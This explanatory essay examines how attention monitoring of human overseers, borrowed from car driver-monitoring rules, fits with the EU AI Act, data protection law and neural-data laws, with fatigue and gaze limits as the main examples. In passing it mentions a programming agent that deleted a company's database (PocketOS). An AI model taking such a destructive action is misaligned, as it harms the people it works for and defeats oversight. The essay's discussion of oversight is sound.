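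None of these rules requires a brain sensor, and carmakers can meet every requirement with cameras, seat and belt sensors, and the car's controls. They could add a brain sensor, since the signs of driver availability in Regulation 157 are only examples and the EU allows extra measures of "cognitive distraction".

A broader UN regulation on automated driving probably won't change this. UNECE's forum approved it in June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). It will become Regulation 185 unless more than a fifth of the countries in the underlying agreement object within six months of the United Nations (2026) notice of 30 July. AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, a blog post by a company that sells car security software, says that a car that relies on a human must check that the person is ready before handing over control. The draft again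 refers to gaze directed at the driving task, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

In October 2026, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and a European safety group proposed a change that would require the car to cancel the handover and bring itself to a safe state if the person isn't suitably engaged when the handover time runs out, according to GlobalAutoRegs. This seems sensible, because a hand on the wheel would no longer be enough to make an unready person responsible for the car.

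### How well the monitoring works

The time limits are a compromise between catching dangerous glances and limiting the number of warnings. A 2006 study of everyday driving found that glances away from the road of more than two seconds at least doubled the risk of a crash or near-crash, according to *New Driver Monitoring Requirements for Assisted Driving*, a critique by the European Transport Safety Council. All the limits in the table for a single glance are longer than two seconds. A two-second limit would produce many more warnings, and drivers might switch the system off, which the EU rules allow. A review for the European Commission found that researchers had proposed contradictory limits for the total time a driver can safely spend looking at a distracting task.

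A 3.5-second limit on looking away from the road would have warned the safety operator in Tempe about 2.5 seconds before impact, and the car needed about 2.1 seconds to stop. Regulation 171's five-second limit would have warned her at about the moment she looked up anyway.

Regulators have little evidence about how many crashes their rules prevent. In January 2026, a UNECE working party discussed a new version of Regulation 171 that would strengthen driver monitoring but also allow more hands-off driving. China's representative asked whether anyone had evidence that the earlier versions were safe enough, and Norway's raised a similar question, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026). The official in charge of the draft replied that each new version added uses and was not meant to fix safety problems. The chair said safety data from any delegation would be welcome.

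False alarms get less attention than missed cases. Euro NCAP asks manufacturers to report the true positive rate, or recall. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the car parts suppliers' association CLEPA sees no need to add positive predictive value (precision) or specificity, the share of alert drivers that a system correctly leaves alone. Without at least one of these, a buyer can't tell a good drowsiness detector from one that goes off constantly. As a partial safeguard, Euro NCAP drives each car on the road and may withhold points if drivers would find the monitoring seriously unacceptable, according to its *Driver Monitoring Test Procedure* (2026).

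In the EU's spot checks, the test driver has no glasses, hat or beard unless the manufacturer chooses otherwise. Euro NCAP, by contrast, requires systems to work for drivers of all skin tones, drivers wearing clear glasses and drivers with beards more than 15 cm long.

There is better evidence from lorries, where Fitzharris and colleagues (2017) studied a camera system that detects signs of fatigue in commercial drivers. When the system warned drivers in the cab, fatigue events fell by about two-thirds compared with a period when it only recorded them. When it also alerted the company, they fell by more than 90%. The researchers counted signs of fatigue rather than crashes, but the effect was large, and driver fatigue clearly matters.

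### What the EU AI Act asks of overseers

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is the best-known legal requirement for human oversight of AI. It covers only "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, assess creditworthiness or form part of certain medical devices. It would usually not cover an ordinary programming agent like the one that deleted the PocketOS database.

The article requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, spot unexpected behaviour, interpret the output correctly, and disregard or reverse it. The system must also have a stop button or something similar that brings it to a safe halt. For some uses of remote biometric identification, such as face recognition, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

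The design must also enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, which the Act describes as a tendency to rely too much on a system's output. This requirement is modest because knowing about a bias doesn't remove it, just as urging Mackworth's observers to be especially attentive did not help them.

Article 26 separately requires deployers, the organisations that use these systems, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. This addresses some problems that sensors can't detect, such as an overseer who doesn't understand the work or isn't allowed to stop it.

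Neither article requires anyone to measure an overseer's attention. The Act has no equivalent of the five-second limit in Regulation 171 and doesn't set a minimum share of errors that an overseer must catch. A company could decide that it needs planted errors or workload limits to make oversight effective, but the Act doesn't require them.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but amendments agreed that year postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules.

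### What an employer may not infer

Since 2 February 2025, Article 5 of the AI Act has prohibited using AI to infer people's emotions in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. A company that breaks this rule can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

Fatigue is not an emotion under the Act. Its preamble classes fatigue and pain as physical states, and gives the example of systems that detect fatigue in professional pilots or drivers to prevent accidents. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices make the same distinction. They limit the ban to inferences from biometric data, which includes measurements of the body and behaviour such as facial expressions or typing rhythm. A log of how often someone approves an agent's requests would not normally count as biometric data.

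Attention is harder to classify. Under the guidelines, a school may not use emotion recognition to infer students' interest and attention, but it may use software that tracks where students look during an online exam, because that software doesn't infer an emotion. A monitor that records which lines of code an overseer looked at resembles the exam software, but one that calculates an "engagement score" from her face or heartbeat looks more like the prohibited system.

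The safety exception may not help, because under the guidelines it covers protecting life and health but not property. An air traffic control centre could therefore rely on it more easily than a software company trying to protect its database. The guidelines also rule out general monitoring of stress, even for health and safety reasons.

| Use of a worker's biometric data | Position under the emotion ban |
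|---|---|
| Inferring boredom or frustration to judge performance | Banned |
| General monitoring of stress or burnout | Banned, according to the guidelines |
| Detecting fatigue to prevent accidents | Allowed |
| Recording where an overseer looks | Probably allowed |
| Scoring engagement to protect lives | Unsettled, but the safety exception may apply |
| Scoring engagement to protect data or property | Unsettled, and banned if engagement counts as an emotion |

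The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the ban means. Even a permitted monitor might be a high-risk system, because the Act's list of such systems includes AI that monitors and evaluates workers' behaviour. If so, the monitor itself would need human oversight.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation also requires employers to have a legal basis for collecting personal data and to collect only what is necessary. Brain and heart recordings can count as health data, which the regulation protects more strictly. The overseer's consent is rarely enough to make the collection lawful, because regulators doubt that employees can freely refuse their employer.

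The weak evidence for these sensors is therefore also a legal problem. An employer would struggle to argue that recording an overseer's EEG is necessary, because nobody has shown that EEG predicts missed errors, and the employer could instead plant errors and check directly whether the overseer catches them.

### New laws on neural data

Some places now protect brain data specifically. Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity and information drawn from it. Two years later, its Supreme Court ordered Emotiv, a company that sells EEG headsets, to delete a former senator's brain data. In the United States, Colorado and California added neural data to their privacy laws in 2024, and Montana and Connecticut followed in 2025.

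In the United States, Colorado's and California's privacy laws regulate neural data but do not forbid employers to collect it. Colorado's law does not cover people acting as employees, whereas California's does and lets them limit some uses of their sensitive data.

It is also unclear which sensors the state neural data laws cover. California's definition includes measurements of activity in the central or peripheral nervous system, but not information inferred from non-neural data. EEG clearly qualifies. fNIRS only infers brain activity from blood oxygen, so a company could argue that it falls outside the definition. Skin conductance raises a similar question, because nerves control the sweat glands but the device measures sweat. It is easier to exclude under Connecticut's definition, which covers only the central nervous system.

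### Stress, evasion and blame

Even where monitoring is legal, it may make oversight worse. An overseer may worry about her engagement score, and the monitor could register her stress as engagement. She may also learn to get good scores instead of doing the job, for instance by keeping her eyes on the screen while thinking about something else.

False accusations are likely if an employer treats alarms as evidence of misconduct. In the earlier calculation for a takeover model, only 0.4% of alarms were correct when one takeover in a thousand was bad. If an employer reprimanded someone after every alarm, nearly every reprimand would follow a false alarm.

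Monitoring can also shift blame onto the overseer. A car approved under Regulation 157 must record when it issued a takeover request because the driver was unavailable. That record can help investigators establish what happened, but a similar record of an overseer's attention could mislead them. If she missed an error that no reviewer could reasonably have recognised while the log showed "low engagement", her employer might blame her rather than the system or the workload. After the Tempe crash, prosecutors charged the safety operator but not Uber.

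The motoring federation FIA argues in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* that responsibility should not pass to the user while an automated system is driving. The equivalent for AI would be that an organisation can't make someone responsible for an agent's actions merely by asking them to watch it.

Lorry and mining companies already check workers for fatigue, and the lorry study found a large benefit. This gives supporters of monitoring a good reply to the claim that monitoring at work is always unacceptable or useless. An AI overseer on a night shift can fall asleep as easily as a lorry driver, and a camera that detected this would be useful.

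But those companies mostly look for drowsiness, which has visible signs and a simple remedy. An overseer who is awake but approving everything without thinking may show no such signs. Most of the improvement in the lorry study came from warning the driver in the cab, so the study doesn't show that employers need individual records to get the benefit. An organisation could therefore send fatigue warnings only to the overseer, let her take a break without penalty, and keep the data out of performance reviews.
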